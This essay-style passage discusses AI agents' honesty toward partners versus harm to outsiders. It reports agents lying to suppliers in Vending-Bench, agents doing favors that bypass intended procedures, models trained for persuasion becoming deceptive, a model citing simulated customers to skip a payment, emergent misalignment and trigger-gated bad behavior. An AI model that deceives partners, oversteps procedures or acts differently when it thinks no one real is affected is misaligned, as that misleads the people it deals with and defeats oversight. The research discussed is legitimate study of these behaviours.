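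Agents can harm others by cooperating even when nobody is trying to profit. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines AI agents that do each other favors at work, bypassing the intended procedures and causing harm later. Agents obeyed when the experimenters told them to send requests only to administrators, but the rate of harm stayed at about 45% because the agents in charge of the resources still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel. Telling agents to change only what their own tasks required ended the favors. Harm still occurred 33% of the time when the agents had no communication channel, so favors were not its only cause.

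### When a lie is worth telling

Suppliers could deter much of the dishonesty in Vending-Bench by checking what they are told. Suppose the laundry's purchasing agent can save $2,000 a year on soap by inventing a competitor's quote. If the supplier finds out, it refuses to lower the price and stops dealing with the laundry, which costs the laundry $8,000. The lie is profitable on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 20%. A supplier who asked to see the competitor's invoice would easily raise the chance above 20%.

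Vending-Bench also makes lying more attractive than it would be in many real businesses. The agent knows that nothing counts after its year ends, so it has little reason to protect its reputation near the end. Klein and Leffler expected sellers to cheat in this situation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a benchmark from the same year that tested repeated play, reputation, outside mediators and binding contracts as ways to make AI agents cooperate. The paper reports that models that reasoned better were quicker to cheat when they played only once. If that pattern holds, more capable agents will rely more on calculation, and their honesty will depend more on whether somebody is checking.

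But suppliers check for their own benefit. If they start to catch one false quote in four, the purchasing agent will stop lying about soap, but the laundry will keep releasing solvent into the river. Better detection would turn today's unreliable agents into the ones in the growth maximizer's argument, which are honest with partners while harming others.

Some partners fail to detect a lie because they like what they hear. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became better at this but less honest.

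| Competing for | Gain | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Voters | 4.9% larger vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Attention | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behavior, by 16.3% |

The largest of these increases must be relative to the rate before training, since no rate can rise by more than 100 percentage points. For example, if one post in a hundred contained disinformation before training, nearly three in a hundred did afterwards. If the marketing figure is also relative, and ten advertisements in a hundred were deceptive before training, between eleven and twelve were afterwards. These misaligned behaviors appeared even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to be truthful.

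Customers and voters have leverage, but the audiences in this experiment used it to reward the model that misled them. A real shop would lose some of its gains if customers later discovered the truth, so the figures probably overstate how much a shop gains by deceiving customers over a long relationship. The false election message is harder to correct because voters may never learn which message misled them, and it also harms people who have no vote.

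### One bad habit leading to others

Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests that bad conduct in one area can spread to others. An agent that lies to suppliers in Vending-Bench might therefore behave badly elsewhere too, though its lies could also be limited to suppliers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, or trained it further, on a narrow set of examples that taught it to write code with security holes without warning the user. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on subjects unrelated to code.

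*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows that training a model on risky financial data can also make it less honest. After Llama-3.3-70B was trained on this data, its share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Its honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie.

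If training an agent to ignore the villagers had the same effect, the growth maximizer's agents would start lying to the hotel, and a hotel manager would have a good reason to look at the river before signing a contract. AI agents would resemble the people in Jordan and colleagues' trust games, where those who had helped a stranger were also more honest with a partner.

However, these experiments trained models to harm their own users, by giving them reckless financial advice or unsafe code. The mistreatment then spread to other conversations with users. It doesn't follow that an agent taught to be honest with users and careless about villagers would become dishonest with users.

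Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but notes that its cause is unsettled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds it much less robust. A handful of good examples seemed to realign the misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. After the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

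Both findings may be right, since an effect can be both easy to produce and easy to disturb. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment was broad but uneven, so a model might behave badly on some questions and normally on others. Part of the measured effect could also be a general loss of ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore tests eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately, compares each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same kind, and measures capability.

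### Keeping honesty and harm apart

Betley and colleagues found two ways to stop the misalignment from spreading. When the user in the training examples said the unsafe code was for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. When the examples included unsafe code only after a particular trigger, the model behaved badly only when the trigger was present.

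Either method might suit a growth maximizer. She could train her agent on examples that give an innocent-sounding reason for skipping the filter, such as a permit that allows it. Or she could train it to neglect the river only in messages about waste water, which no customer would ever see. None of these experiments tested this, and a trigger could set off the bad behavior in front of a customer, but the results suggest that a careful owner could contain the damage to her agents' honesty.

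*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests a more direct method. As a model writes, its internal activity is long lists of numbers, and some directions in those numbers correspond to recognizable traits. The experimenters found a direction for honesty in the original model and used two versions of a procedure to shift the misaligned model's activity in that direction.

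| Model | Honesty on MASK | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful training | 56.3% | 0% |
| After the harmful training | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered toward honesty, version one | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered toward honesty, version two | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The steered models were considerably more honest than the original model, but more than a fifth of their answers were still misaligned. Steering toward honesty also reduced other misconduct, so the two are connected, but fixing dishonesty does not necessarily fix the rest. A supplier who cared only about honest quotes would have preferred the steered models to the original.

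A misaligned answer in this experiment did not necessarily harm outsiders, and steering adjusts a finished model rather than training it. The growth maximizer might still use something similar to make her agents more truthful with hotels without making them care about the village.

### Agents that can read each other

Partners might learn more about an AI agent than they could about a person, because they might be able to read its code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code before acting. As *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains, the programs are in equilibrium when neither player could do better by switching to a different program.

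In the earlier example, two traders make $10,000 each if both are honest and $4,000 each if both cheat. Suppose each sends a program that trades honestly if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. Both traders make $10,000. If one of them sends a different program, the other's program cheats, and the trader who switched can make at most $4,000. Two entirely selfish traders can therefore trust each other in a single deal, even with no conscience and no reputation to protect.

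This rule is impractical because a single extra space in one program's code would prevent cooperation. A program can instead try to prove how the other will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the outcome of every pairing among eight programs, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proofs. An AI agent wrote some of the proofs. One of the eight programs, DupocBot, cheats unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, allows two such programs to cooperate even if their code differs.

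Reading an opponent's code has been hard in practice. In a 2013 tournament, analyzing the opponent's program worked so badly that the top finishers did not use it. Organizers of a later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents. Language models may do better, because they can both write such programs and interpret those written by others. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* reports that the models developed ways to read an opponent's code and adapt to it.

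DupocBot's proof establishes only that the other program will cooperate with DupocBot, so a growth maximizer's program can pass regardless of how it affects the village. The traders could also require a filter. Suppose both programs are honest only with a program that also pays $3,000 for a filter, and cheat all others. Each trader then makes $7,000, and one who drops the filter makes at most $4,000, so both keep it even if neither cares about the river. But the programs without the filter requirement are also in equilibrium, and they earn each trader $10,000. Being able to read the code makes either arrangement possible, and selfish traders would choose the polluting one because it earns them more.

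*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* applies the same openness to a game in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. Players whose strategies commit them to cooperate under similar conditions can recognize each other and cooperate. This could help a player who has no say in one round but might divide the money in the next. But the villagers have no program for anyone to read, and the laundry's owner does not expect to be in their position.

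A hotel manager who expected to lose her leverage would have a reason to search the laundry agent's code more carefully. She might find an instruction to be honest only with customers who can leave, or test the agent on an invented case in which the hotel has no other supplier. This could expose a growth-maximizing laundry owner who would otherwise have kept a spotless record until she no longer needed the hotel. The owner could respond by adding a permanent promise to treat former customers well that still left out the village. She could also replace the whole program after the inspection, unless the hotel had a way to prevent it.

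The behavior of most current agents comes from billions of numbers inside a language model rather than a few readable instructions, so a partner would have to look for signs of honesty in the model's internal activity. The available signs are still unreliable and fall well short of the mind reading that Millidge considered. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict some of the misalignment that fine-tuning would cause, but *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence for a stable internal mark of emergent misalignment. A supplier with a reliable test would probably use it to check whether the agent was lying about soap.

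### A laundry, a hotel and a village

None of these experiments varied harm to partners and harm to outsiders separately, which is needed to test the growth maximizer's argument. Researchers could do this by training four copies of one model, each on a different set of examples from a simulated laundry business.

| Training examples | Treatment of the hotel | Treatment of the village |
|---|---|---|
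| Set A | Honest | Filters the water |
| Set B | Honest | Dumps the solvent |
| Set C | Cheats | Filters the water |
| Set D | Cheats | Dumps the solvent |

The sets should match in length and style, because response length affected the earlier results, and the researchers should check that all four copies remain equally capable. They would then put each copy in charge of a different business, such as a trucking company, where it could lie to customers about deliveries and send noisy trucks past a school at night. Copy B's results matter most, because if it lies to customers no more often than copy A does, an agent can learn to neglect outsiders without becoming a worse partner.

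The researchers should also vary whether customers can discover a lie, and leave the end date unknown. That would show whether an agent is honest only when somebody might check. In some runs, customers' agents could see the company's record with the school before agreeing on a price. If these agents offered worse terms to a company that woke the neighborhood, even when its deliveries had always been reliable, the market would give outsiders some protection.

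However, results from a simulation might be misleading. On a slide published by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs warned that models behave differently in simulations. Claude Fable 5 had cited its customers being simulated as a reason to skip a payment. An agent could dump a simulated solvent for the same reason, so some of the runs should involve a small real business and outsiders who would actually lose something, with their consent and compensation afterwards.

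The results could also show how much the filter is worth to a hotel as a signal. Suppose 12% of agents trained like copy B later cheated their hotels, compared with 4% of those trained like copy A. A hotel that would lose $20,000 a year to a cheat should pay up to $1,600 a year more for an agent like copy A, which is just over half the cost of the filter.
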